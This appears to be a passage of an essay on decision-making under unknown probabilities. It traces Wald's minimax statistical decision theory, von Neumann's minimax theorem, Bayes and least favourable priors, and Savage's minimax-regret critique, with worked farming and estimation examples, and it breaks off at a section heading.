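# From Wald's minimax decision rules to nature-as-adversary models of uncertainty

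## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Decision theory studies how to choose between actions whose results depend on unknown facts. Its standard advice is to assign a probability to each possibility and take the action with the best average result. Another rule, meant for people who have no such probabilities, is to choose as if an opponent were going to decide the unknown facts. The mathematician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics around this rule between 1939 and 1950. Economists gave the rule axioms in the 1980s, and computer scientists use a version of it in learning theory. Since 2020 it has also been the core of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning agents that comes out of AI safety research.

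### Acts, states and priors

A farmer has one field and must sow all of it with crop A or crop B, before knowing whether the year will be dry or wet. The two crops are the *acts*. A *state of nature* is a way the world might be that affects the result of an act and that the decision maker does not control. Here there are two, a dry year (s₁) and a wet year (s₂), and each act has a payoff in each state:

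| Act | s₁ (dry) | s₂ (wet) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 |

The statistician Leonard Savage popularised this way of laying out a decision in a 1951 review of Wald's work. Savage's example was whether to carry an umbrella, as Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*.

The payoffs are in units of *utility*, a number for how good a result is for the decision maker. The scale is set up so that averages mean something: an even chance of 0 or 10 is exactly as good as 5 for certain. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, held before any observation comes in. With two states it comes down to one number, the probability p of a dry year. The *expected utility* of an act is its average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability:

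- A: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 10p
- B: p × 6 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 + 3p

The two are equal at p = 7/13, or about 0.54. A is better when p is lower than that, and B is better when it is higher. A farmer who puts the chance of a dry year at 0.5 should sow A (5 against 4.5), and one who puts it at 0.6 should sow B (4.8 against 4). The decision therefore depends on the prior, and a fairly small disagreement about it is enough to change the crop.

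The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice and counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it. The farmer has decent grounds for p = 0.3 if a century of rainfall records includes thirty dry years, but not if the field is in newly settled country or the climate is shifting, because then there are no comparable years to count. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for the first kind of case, where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, and "uncertainty" for the second, where the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. *Knightian uncertainty*, or *ambiguity*, now means uncertainty to which the decision maker assigns no single probability distribution. Knight did not propose a new rule for it.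 He thought that people facing a single case turn their guess into a probability anyway and treat it like any other probability.

One way to choose a prior without evidence is to treat the two kinds of year as equally likely, which favours A. But the farmer could also list three kinds of year (drought, ordinary dry, wet), with the same payoffs in both kinds of dry year. Equal odds now give a dry year two chances in three, and B has the higher expected payoff, 5 against about 3.3. The choice therefore depends on how the farmer divides up the years, even though the weather is the same.

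### The worst case as a rule

*Maximin* does without the prior. It tells the decision maker to find the worst payoff of each act and take the act whose worst payoff is best. In symbols, with u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, the target is

max over a of ( min over s of u(a, s) ).

A's worst payoff is 0 and B's is 3, so a farmer who follows maximin sows B. In the tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich calls an act's worst payoff its security level. B's security level is 3, so a farmer who sows it will get at least 3 in any year.

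Statisticians usually count losses instead of payoffs and call the rule *minimax*. It chooses the act whose greatest loss is smallest. Suppose the farmer measures loss as the shortfall from 10 in either kind of year. A then loses 10 or 0 and B loses 4 or 7, so the rule again chooses B, because 7 is less than 10. The two versions always agree as long as losses in every state are measured from the same figure.

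A's worst case is a dry year and B's is a wet one, so the choice of B isn't based on a single forecast of the weather. It would make sense if an opponent saw the crop first and then picked the weather. Sniedovich describes maximin this way, as a game in which the decision maker moves first and nature responds with the worst available state. This description borrows from game theory, where the opponent is real.

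### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a *two-person zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. The game can be written as a table in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in the cell. John von Neumann laid the foundations in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). He counted roulette, chess and bridge as games, and reduced them all to a manageable form with the notion of a strategy, a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that might come up. The players then make a single simultaneous choice of plans, and expected values account for chance events such as dice rolls and card shuffles. Kjeldsen (2001), who examines the paper in detail in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, quotes his image of a value "being tugged at from two sides", by one player who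 wants it large and another who wants it small.

Suppose a malicious rainmaker chooses the weather. If the farmer moves first and the rainmaker can see the crop, the rainmaker answers A with a dry year, for a payoff of 0, and B with a wet year, for a payoff of 3. The farmer therefore chooses B and gets 3. If the rainmaker moves first, the farmer answers a dry year with B, for 6, and a wet year with A, for 10, so the rainmaker makes it dry and the farmer gets 6. Moving second is worth 3 units to the farmer. No cell in the table is stable, because in each of the four either the farmer or the rainmaker would do better by switching.

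Von Neumann got round this by letting the players randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's options. The player sets the odds and lets a chance device make the choice (von Neumann imagined drawing numbers from an urn). Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains the effect with rock-paper-scissors. If a player has to announce "rock" in advance, the opponent can win by playing paper. But if the player announces only the odds, and gives each option a probability of one third, no reply does better than break even on average, as long as the opponent doesn't know the result of the draw.

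The farmer can also randomize, sowing A with probability x and B otherwise. The expected payoff is then 6 − 6x in a dry year and 3 + 7x in a wet one. Raising x lowers the dry-year payoff and raises the wet-year payoff, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at x = 3/13. The farmer then expects 60/13, about 4.62, in either kind of year, and a rainmaker who knows the odds cannot lower that expected payoff by choosing the weather.

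The rainmaker wants to keep the farmer's expected payoff as low as possible. If the year is dry with probability p, the farmer can expect 10 − 10p from A or 3 + 3p from B, and will take the larger. The larger is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 7/13, where it is again 60/13. So even when moving first, the farmer can guarantee an expected 60/13, and the rainmaker can hold the farmer to that amount. This closes the gap between 3 and 6, and neither side gains by waiting for the other to move.

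Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* states that this happens in every finite zero-sum game. Write M for the payoff table, and x and y for the two players' mixed strategies, so that the row player's expected payoff is xᵀMy. Then

max over x of ( min over y of xᵀMy ) = min over y of ( max over x of xᵀMy ).

The left side is what the row player can guarantee by moving first, the right side is what that player gets by moving second, and the number both sides equal is the *value* of the game.

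Roughgarden gives a short modern proof. The player who moves second doesn't need to randomise, because against known odds some single option is at least as good as any mixture. If the row player moves first, they therefore choose odds that make v as large as possible, where v can't exceed the expected payoff in any column. If the column player moves first, they choose odds that make w as small as possible, where w can't be below the expected payoff in any row. Both problems are *linear programs*, which maximise or minimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. They are each other's *dual*, meaning that they use the same table with the roles of rows and columns exchanged. By a standard theorem, two such programs have the same optimal value, so v = w.

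Von Neumann himself took a different route, proving that a *saddle point* exists, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Kjeldsen argues that he recognised the link with linear inequalities only in the years after his 1928 paper, although earlier accounts had read it into that paper. His version also applied beyond payoff tables to continuous payoff functions, provided that whenever two of a player's strategies both secure at least a given payoff against the same reply, every blend of them does too.

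### Nature as the opponent

The rainmaker's mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the states of nature, so mathematically it is a prior. The value p = 7/13 is the prior at which A and B came out equal earlier, because a hostile opponent does best by picking odds that give the farmer no advantage in favouring either crop. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* similarly treats a statistical problem as a zero-sum game in which a statistician plays against nature, and nature's mixed strategy is a probability measure.

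Unlike the rainmaker, the weather has no known interest in the farmer's income, and this removes the best reason for playing 3/13. Against a real opponent, caution makes sense because the opponent will exploit any departure from it. But if one year in ten happens to be dry, A brings in 9 on average, while the mixture still brings in 4.62. The mixture guarantees an expected payoff of 60/13 whatever the weather, provided the weather does not depend on the farmer's draw. We still need an argument for why a decision maker should care about that guarantee more than about anything else.

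In Wald's theory, the experimenter tries to minimise risk, which means expected loss. Giocoli quotes him conceding in 1950 that one can hardly say nature wishes to maximise it. But Wald added that, because nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if nature did. The claim is modest and the argument for it is weak, since not knowing what the weather will be is no evidence that it will be bad.

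Two objections follow, and both recur in every later form of the theory. The first is that the rule is too pessimistic. Kjeldsen notes that critics found von Neumann's solution too defensive even for games with real opponents, and the objection is stronger when the opponent is nature. If A's payoff in a wet year rises from 10 to 10,000, a farmer who follows maximin still sows B. If the farmer randomises, the optimal chance of sowing A even falls, from 3 in 13 to 3 in 10,003, because a smaller chance is now enough to make up for B's lower payoff in a wet year.

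Sniedovich has an example with more options. A public facility can have one of five levels of protection against natural disasters, and the table gives the total cost (protection plus damage) in millions of dollars under five scenarios:

| Protection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
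| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Minimax selects the very high level, which is the most expensive choice in four of the five scenarios and saves only one million over the next best choice in the fifth. Sniedovich defends this by comparing the extra cost to an insurance premium, and argues that a worst-case rule works as intended when it selects an option that does well in the worst cases. He also grants that people who lived by the rule would find normal life impossible.

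A further reply to the charge of pessimism is that calling the premium too high requires some idea of how likely scenario 5 is, which a decision maker under Knightian uncertainty is supposed not to have. This seems right for someone with no idea of the probabilities, but hardly anyone is that ignorant. The farmer may be unable to name a probability for a dry year and still be sure that it is not 0.99.

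That suggests restricting the opponent to a *set of priors*, the probability distributions that the decision maker considers possible, and ranking acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised this rule, *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989. If the farmer considers any p between 0.2 and 0.4 possible, A's lowest expected utility is 6 and B's is 3.6, so the rule selects A and is much less pessimistic than maximin. If the farmer considers every p from 0 to 1 possible, the rule is equivalent to maximin.

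The second objection applies here, because no rule determines which set of probabilities to use. With p between 0.4 and 0.7, the lowest values are 3 for A and 4.2 for B, so the farmer goes back to sowing B. The list of scenarios in the disaster table has the same problem. If scenario 5 is removed as too far-fetched, minimax selects high protection instead of very high. It selects medium if scenario 4 is also removed, low if scenario 3 is removed too, and no protection if only scenario 1 is left. The rule is the same each time, so whoever draws up the list determines the level of protection.

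## Wald's minimax theory of statistical decisions, 1939–1950

Unlike the farmer, who had to choose a crop without any evidence, a statistician usually has data or will have some soon, and so chooses a way of responding to whatever the data turn out to be. Abraham Wald built his theory around that choice. He trained as a geometer in Vienna, lost his post when the Nazis took over Austria in 1938, and moved to the United States, where he took up statistics at Columbia University. An article he published in 1939 already contained the main ideas. Jacob Wolfowitz, his student and later his collaborator, thought it was probably Wald's most important single paper, according to MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald*.

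### One problem instead of several

Statistical theory in the 1930s dealt with two main problems. In *estimation*, the statistician uses a sample to guess an unknown number, such as the share of defective shells in a shipment. In *hypothesis testing*, the statistician accepts or rejects a statement about that number, such as that it is below 5 per cent. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed a theory of testing that distinguishes rejecting a true hypothesis (a type I error) from failing to reject a false one (a type II error). The statistician fixes the probability of a type I error in advance and then minimizes the probability of a type II error.

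Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, pointed to problems that are neither estimation nor testing. For example, a manufacturer who must keep a product's quality between two limits has to decide from a sample whether it is too low, acceptable or too high. The manufacturer could estimate the quality and see where the estimate falls, but Wald thought this was by no means the best answer. He only hinted at why, but one reason is that shipping a bad batch may cost far more than stopping the production line unnecessarily. In that case, the manufacturer should sometimes stop the line even though the estimate is just inside the limits.

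Wald's general formulation covers all of these cases. The statistician needs a *decision function*, a rule that assigns a decision to every possible sample. The problem is estimation if the decisions are numbers, and testing if the only decisions are "accept" and "reject". The manufacturer's problem has three decisions.

Comparing decision functions requires knowing how bad each mistake would be. Wald used a *loss function* (he called it a weight function), which gives the loss from each decision in each state of nature. He held that choosing this function was not a mathematical or statistical question, because the choice depends on the purpose of the investigation. In industrial production, the losses can often be measured in money. Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of the time, rejected this step. Giocoli quotes him writing in 1955 that "in inductive inference we introduce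 no cost functions for faulty judgments", on the grounds that one cannot assume the consequences of an error can be evaluated. His objection is fair for a scientific theory whose uses nobody can foresee, but less convincing for a navy that has to accept or reject a shipment of shells.

The third part of the theory grew out of a navy problem. In early 1943 Captain Garret Schuyler complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that ordnance tests used far too many rounds, when an experienced officer could often see the answer after the first few hundred. According to Giocoli, Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman guessed that a test that could stop early might be just as reliable with fewer rounds on average. They took the problem to Wald, who by April had a solution, the *sequential probability ratio test*.

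To choose between two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, the tester divides the probability of the data so far under H₁ by their probability under H₀ after each observation. If the ratio reaches an upper limit A, the tester stops and accepts H₁. If it falls to a lower limit B, the tester stops and accepts H₀. Otherwise, the tester takes another observation. As Schneeweiss (2005) explains in *Abraham Wald*, Wald showed that A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α) are good approximations for error probabilities α (wrongly rejecting H₀) and β (wrongly rejecting H₁). Suppose a good lot (H₀) has 10 per cent defective shells, a bad lot (H₁) has 30 per cent, and both error probabilities are 5 per cent. Then A is 19 and B is 1/19. Each defective shell multiplies the ratio by 3 and each sound one multiplies it by 7/9, so the tester rejects the lot if the first three shells are defective and accepts it if the first twelve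 are sound.

A sequential decision function also determines when to stop taking observations. In his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald added the expected cost of observations to the expected loss, which made the ordinary fixed-sample test a special case.

### Risk and admissibility

Write θ for the state of nature, x for the sample, δ for a decision function and L(θ, d) for the loss from decision d in state θ. The *risk* of δ in state θ is its expected loss over the samples that could turn up in that state:

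r(θ, δ) = E[ L(θ, δ(x)) ], with x drawn from the distribution that belongs to θ.

Since θ is unknown, a decision function doesn't have a single risk. It has a *risk function*, with one value for each state.

Suppose the farmer can wait to see whether the autumn is dry before sowing. Autumn is dry before 80 per cent of dry years and before 20 per cent of wet ones. With losses again measured as the shortfall from 10, there are four decision functions:

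| Decision function | Risk in a dry year | Risk in a wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Always sow A | 10 | 0 |
| Always sow B | 4 | 7 |
| B after a dry autumn, A after a wet one | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| A after a dry autumn, B after a wet one | 8.8 | 5.6 |

The figure of 5.2, for example, is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10. Sowing A after a dry autumn and B after a wet one has a higher risk in both kinds of year than doing the reverse. One decision function *dominates* another if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A decision function is *admissible* if no other dominates it.

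Wald's first principle was to use only admissible decision functions, and he saw scarcely any argument against it. But it rules out little. The other three functions in the table are all admissible, and so are some random mixtures of them.

A statistician who has a prior π can go further and compare average risks. The average risk r(π, δ) weights the risk in each state by the prior probability of that state, and the decision function that minimises it is the *Bayes rule* for π. Wald called this very reasonable for someone who has a prior, but he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct one. He preferred the *minimax rule*, which minimises the greatest risk in any state:

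min over δ of ( max over θ of r(θ, δ) ).

In the table, the lowest maximum is 5.2, so a farmer who doesn't randomise should follow the autumn.

### The game against nature

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. A year later, Wald described the statistical problem as a zero-sum game, the first "game against Nature", according to Giocoli. The statistician picks a decision function δ, nature picks a state θ, and the risk r(θ, δ) is the statistician's loss and nature's gain. Nature's mixed strategies are again priors, and the statistician's are randomised decision functions. Wald had already proposed minimising the maximum risk in 1939, and the book gave him a mathematical setting for that idea.

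Randomising helps the farmer here too. If the farmer ignores the autumn and sows B with probability 19/34, and otherwise follows the autumn, the risk is about 4.53 in either kind of year. The lowest expected loss the farmer could guarantee without observing the autumn was about 5.38.

The rainmaker's best reply is to make the year dry with probability 14/17, or about 0.82. Always sowing B and following the autumn then have the same average risk, again 4.53, and the farmer has nothing better. This is the *least favourable prior*, the prior against which even the best response has the highest expected loss. In symbols, it maximises

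min over δ of r(π, δ).

Before the farmer could look at the autumn, the least favourable probability of a dry year was 7/13, or about 0.54. The climate and crops are the same in both cases. So the least favourable prior depends on the losses and on what the decision maker can observe, and isn't an estimate of how often dry years come.

Treating a statistical problem as a game against nature is still useful for calculation. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that nature's side of the game is often easier to solve. One can look for the least favourable prior first and then work out the Bayes rule for it.

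### Estimating a success rate

Suppose n independent trials have produced X successes, and the unknown state of nature is p, which now stands for the success rate rather than the probability of a dry year. The loss is the squared error, (estimate − p)². Hodges and Lehmann showed in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (1950) that the statistician doesn't need to randomise when the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is.

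The obvious estimate, X/n, is right on average, so its risk equals its variance, p(1 − p)/n. This is greatest at p = 1/2, which suggests that a hostile nature would choose success rates near one half. The derivation below follows Hoff's lecture notes, *Minimax estimation* (2013).

A convenient family of priors is Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. When a and b are equal, the distribution is symmetric around one half, and larger values concentrate it there. Under squared error the Bayes rule is the average of p given the data, which for this prior is

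(X + a)/(n + a + b).

The effect is the same as adding a successes and b failures to the data before taking the proportion. The estimate is now biased, so its risk is its variance plus the square of its bias:

[ np(1 − p) + (a − (a + b)p)² ] / (n + a + b)².

Multiplying out the numerator gives

a² + [n − 2a(a + b)]p + [(a + b)² − n]p².

The risk is the same for every p if both square brackets are zero. The second requires a + b = √n, and the first then requires a = √n/2, so b is √n/2 as well. The prior is therefore Beta(√n/2, √n/2), the rule is

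(X + √n/2)/(n + √n),

and its risk is (n/4)/(n + √n)², which simplifies to 1/(4(1 + √n)²).

It remains to show that this rule is minimax. Any other estimate's maximum risk is at least its average risk under the prior, which is at least the average risk of the Bayes rule, because the Bayes rule minimises average risk. The Bayes rule has constant risk, so its average risk equals its maximum risk. No estimate therefore has a lower maximum risk. The prior is also least favourable, because this rule would have the same average risk under any other prior, and the Bayes rule for that prior would have an average risk no higher.

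For n = 100 the rule is (X + 5)/110, and its risk is 1/484, or about 0.00207, for every p. It compares with X/100 as follows:

| True success rate p | Risk of X/100 | Risk of (X + 5)/110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.2 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The ordinary estimate, X/100, has the lower risk when p is more than about 0.21 from one half. The minimax rule cuts the greatest risk by 17 per cent, but its risk is more than twice that of X/100 at p = 0.1 and about 21 times as high at p = 0.01. The minimax rule's advantage shrinks with more data. With 10,000 trials it is better only when p is within about 0.07 of one half, and it lowers the risk there by no more than 2 per cent.

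The prior also changes with the number of trials. It is Beta(5, 5) for 100 trials and Beta(50, 50) for 10,000, so it is much more tightly concentrated around one half when the statistician plans a bigger experiment. A reasonable person's opinion about a success rate shouldn't depend on how many trials somebody plans to run. The prior isn't unique either. Hoff points out that the Bayes estimate depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments (the averages of p, p² and so on), so any prior with the same first n + 1 moments would give the same rule.

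The minimax estimate also depends on the loss function. Dividing the squared error by p(1 − p) makes an error of a given size count for more when p is near 0 or 1. One could reasonably care more about the difference between 1 and 3 per cent than between 50 and 52 per cent. Under this loss, the ordinary estimate X/n is minimax, because its risk is 1/n for every p and it is the Bayes rule for the uniform prior. Some of the apparent excess pessimism in this example therefore comes from the choice of squared error.

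### When a minimax rule exists

Wald wanted theorems that covered statistical problems in general, not just those with simple solutions like the binomial problem. Schneeweiss states one of his results, which requires the loss to be bounded and the set of decisions to be *compact*. The distance between two decisions is the largest difference between their losses in any state, and the set is compact if every infinite sequence of decisions has a subsequence that converges to a decision in the set. Under these conditions, a minimax rule exists, and so does a Bayes rule for every prior. If there is also a least favourable prior, the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for it.

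Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give a simple example of a decision problem with no minimax rule. There is only one state, the decision can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss is the number itself. Halving any choice halves the loss, so no decision minimizes it.

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, an article with the same title as the book, loosened his earlier conditions. He had required the set of possible distributions to be compact, which fails even for normal distributions with a known variance and an unknown mean, because the mean can be arbitrarily large. For discrete data, he now dropped this requirement. For continuous data, he required only separability, meaning that some countable list of distributions includes members arbitrarily close to every distribution in the set. He also stopped requiring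 the loss to vary continuously with the true distribution. The theory could then cover the simplest loss function for a test, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which jumps at the point where the hypothesis becomes false.

A minimax rule can exist without a least favourable prior. For n observations from a normal distribution with known variance σ² and unknown mean, the sample mean has risk σ²/n whatever the true mean is. Hoff shows that for every prior some other rule has a lower average risk, so the sample mean is not a Bayes rule for any prior. But the lowest achievable average risk under a normal prior approaches σ²/n as the prior's variance grows, and this is enough to prove that the sample mean is minimax. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, called Wald's Bayes method completely satisfactory whenever the minimax estimate is a Bayes rule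 for some prior. They took a different approach to minimax problems, using a lower bound on the variance of estimates.

When a statistician estimates three or more normal means together, the sample means are still minimax, but they are inadmissible because other estimates have a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true means are. A minimax rule can therefore violate Wald's first principle, but only when several rules share the lowest maximum risk, since a unique minimax rule is always admissible.

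### The complete class theorem

A class of decision functions is *complete* if every decision function outside it is dominated by one inside it. In 1947 Wald proved that, under suitable conditions, the Bayes rules form a complete class. Every admissible decision function is then a Bayes rule for some prior, even if the statistician who chose it had no prior in mind.

When there are two states, a graph shows why. Each of the farmer's decision functions is a point, with its risk in a dry year on one axis and its risk in a wet year on the other. Random mixtures fill in the space between the points to make a convex polygon. An admissible function is on the lower left edge, where the farmer can't reduce one risk without increasing the other. Every point on that edge lies on a straight line with no part of the polygon below it. The slope of the line corresponds to a probability of a dry year, and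 all points on the line have the same average risk under that probability. No decision function has a lower average, so the function at that point on the edge is a Bayes rule. Always sowing A is the Bayes rule when the probability of a dry year is below about 0.23, following the autumn is the Bayes rule from there up to 0.82, and always sowing B is the Bayes rule above that.

Conversely, Duanmu and Roy explain that with finitely many states, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability. With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule. The standard example is again the sample mean, which is admissible for estimating a single normal mean but isn't a Bayes rule for any prior. Wald's theorem needs assumptions of compactness and continuity to exclude such cases. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality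 with infinitesimals*, removed these assumptions by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A decision function is admissible exactly when it is optimal among ordinary decision functions under some such prior that gives no state probability zero.

Wald valued the theorem because it shortens the search for a minimax rule, since only Bayes rules need checking. In a 1950 passage that Giocoli quotes, he describes priors and Bayes solutions as "merely … mathematical tools" and does not suggest that a prior actually exists.

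But the theorem is equally useful to Bayesians. They can argue that if an opponent of priors agrees that nobody should use a dominated rule, every remaining rule is one that a Bayesian with some prior would use, so the prior may as well be chosen openly. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that a follower of Wald always chooses as if maximising expected utility under a subjective prior, even when using minimax. For example, a farmer who randomises to guarantee a risk of 4.53 makes a choice that a farmer who put the chance of a dry year at 14/17 could also make.

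The argument seems to me weaker than it sounds at first only if one reads it as a claim about beliefs.

 A Bayesian carries one prior from decision to decision. The theorem supplies a prior for each problem separately, after the statistician has chosen the rule, and the minimax user's prior changes from Beta(5, 5) to Beta(50, 50) when the number of trials goes up. Choosing as if one had a prior in every single problem is compatible with having no stable opinion at all. (Infra-Bayesians have since proved a complete class theorem of their own.)

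### Wald's own case for minimax

None of these theorems justifies minimising the maximum risk, and Wald's few remarks on the question are cautious. Giocoli reports that in 1939 Wald wrote only that the rule "seems reasonable" for someone who decides not to take a prior into account. In the 1942 lectures he called his definition of a best decision function "a very reasonable one, although it is not the only possible one", and granted that any such definition is somewhat arbitrary.

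The lectures contain one positive argument. Under certain conditions a minimax rule has the same risk in every state, so the statistician can state the exact risk without knowing which state is true. Wald compared this to a confidence interval, which covers the unknown value with the same probability whatever that value is. The binomial example shows that the argument is weak. The risk of (X + 5)/110 is constant because the rule gives up accuracy for success rates near 0 and 1. Someone who uses X/100 can also promise a risk of at most 0.0025, and will often do much better.

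By 1945 Wald was describing the statistician as being in "complete ignorance as to Nature's choice". His 1950 book contains the remark, already quoted from Giocoli, that acting as if nature were hostile is "perhaps not unreasonable" when the experimenter doesn't know nature's choice. Elsewhere in the book, Wald writes that a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter", as quoted in slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics.

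A prior distribution may be unavailable for two reasons. The unknown quantity may not be random, like a physical constant, or it may vary from case to case, like the share of defective items in successive lots, without anyone knowing how often each value occurs. In the second situation, people usually know something about these frequencies. If a manufacturer has never seen a lot with more than 10 per cent defective items and finds none in a sample of 100, the minimax rule still gives an estimate of 4.5 per cent.

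Wald did allow for such prior knowledge, since the statistician can leave out of the set of possible distributions anything it rules out and take the worst case over the rest. But his theory takes that set as given, and it cannot treat a lot with 12 per cent defective items as possible but unlikely. Wald and his wife died in a plane crash in India in December 1950, before he could develop the theory further. Savage's review of the book, published the following year, criticised the minimax rule.

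## Rival rules and the first charge of pessimism, 1950–1975

Leonard Savage had been Wald's colleague during the war, in the Columbia research group that took on Captain Schuyler's complaint about wasted shells. When the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asked him to review Wald's 1950 book, he explained the theory to a wider audience and then criticized it. According to Giocoli, he praised minimax as the only rule of comparable generality since Bayes's in 1763. He also found Wald's version of it far too pessimistic.

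### Three complaints in one example

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the simplest example in the same year. As Sniedovich reports it, one act pays 100 in one state and 0 in the other, while a second act pays 1 in both. Maximin selects the second act, and would still do so if the first paid 0 in one state out of a hundred and 100 in all the others. Arrow objected that the hope of a small gain in one state shouldn't outweigh the chance of a large gain in another.

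There are three complaints here. The first is that a single state can settle the choice, however unlikely it is. The second is that the decision maker can't use evidence about which states are likely. The third is that only an act's worst payoff counts, so the 100 could be 2 or a million without changing the choice. Even someone with no such evidence could make the third complaint.

Savage's own charge was mainly that maximin can ignore evidence. Savage (1972), in the second edition of his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, imagines someone about to climb a ladder who realises it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1 whatever its condition. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Maximin requires throwing it away, which may be sensible. But the owner might be able to test the ladder first. If the test could miss a defect,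 any plan that sometimes ends in using the ladder has an expected payoff below −1 when the ladder is defective. A follower of maximin therefore throws the ladder away even after it has passed every test.

### Minimax regret

Savage's remedy was to measure each payoff against what the decision maker could have had in the same state. The *Savage regret* of act a in state s is

max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s),

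and the *minimax regret* rule chooses the act whose greatest regret is smallest. (This is maximin again, applied to regrets with the sign reversed.) Savage preferred the word "loss" because "regret" seemed to him too emotional. He had at first taken the idea to be Wald's own, since in Wald's typical problems the best available payoff is zero in every state and the two versions coincide. Wald told him otherwise, but was "tentatively sympathetic".

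If the ladder is defective, using it has a regret of 9. If it is sound, throwing it away has a regret of 2. Suppose a test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time in either case. An owner who follows the test has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound, and both are well below 2. So the owner should follow the test.

Savage found the same fault and the same cure in an example from Hodges and Lehmann. After n tosses of a coin with an unknown chance p of heads, a forecaster names a number q between 0 and 1 and pays a fine of (1 − q)² if the next toss is heads, or q² if it is tails. The expected fine is

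(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot control the second term, which is greatest when p is 1/2. To minimise the greatest expected fine, the forecaster must say 1/2 and ignore all n tosses. Regret excludes the second term, leaving the problem of estimating a success rate under squared error, and the minimax solution to that problem does use the data.

Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputes that this settles the matter and gives an example in which minimax regret has the fault and ordinary minimax doesn't.

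Minimax regret can use evidence only if it comes as data with known error rates. Savage's readers in 1954 had good reason to think that petrol engines would still be in use in 1970, but they had no such data. Offered an even-money bet that the engines would be obsolete by then, a follower of minimax regret tosses a coin to decide whether to take it, because the greatest possible regret equals the stake whether they accept or refuse. Savage expected everyone to find a bet against obsolescence perfectly sound. He similarly argued that, with 100,000 trials, someone should prefer the minimax estimate of a success rate to the ordinary estimate only if they are at least 84 per cent sure that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6.

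An unlikely state can also determine the choice under minimax regret. The rule gives the sensible answer in Arrow's example, where the greatest regret is 1 for the risky act and 99 for the sure act. But suppose a risky act pays 1,000 in one state out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, while a sure act always pays 1. The risky act's greatest regret is again 1, and the sure act's is 999. The rule therefore selects the risky act even if the one state in which it pays is nearly impossible, because only each act's largest regret counts.

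### An option nobody takes

The farmer's crop A has a payoff of 0 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one, while crop B has payoffs of 6 and 3. The best payoff is 6 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one, so A has regrets of 6 and 0, and B has regrets of 0 and 7. The farmer minimizes the largest regret by sowing A, whereas maximin selects B.

Now a merchant offers a third crop, C = (10, 0). The best payoff in a dry year rises to 10:

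| Crop | Regret in a dry year | Regret in a wet year | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The farmer switches from A to B, although nothing about either crop has changed and nobody is going to sow C. (A farmer who randomises would use C here, but Savage showed that the same thing can happen in other problems when randomising is allowed.)

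The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection, and Savage illustrated it with a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. Savage accepted that such a rule can't be identifying the best act, but argued that a committee might well behave that way. If some members want goose, a group about to settle on chicken may compromise on duck.

Savage took seriously the idea of a committee in which each member has a prior and the group picks the act whose largest expected shortfall, as judged by any member, is smallest. Suppose Peter is certain that 55 per cent of voters backed a proposal, Paul is certain that 45 per cent did, and they must bet jointly on the result. If they agree to follow the majority in a sample of 1,001 ballots, each puts the chance of losing at about 0.0008, and neither has to change his mind. But the rule gives an opinion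 the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do, and someone still has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to count, which is the same problem as choosing a set of priors. Giocoli notes that Savage already called this a real difficulty in his review.

### Optimism, equal odds and a guarded guess

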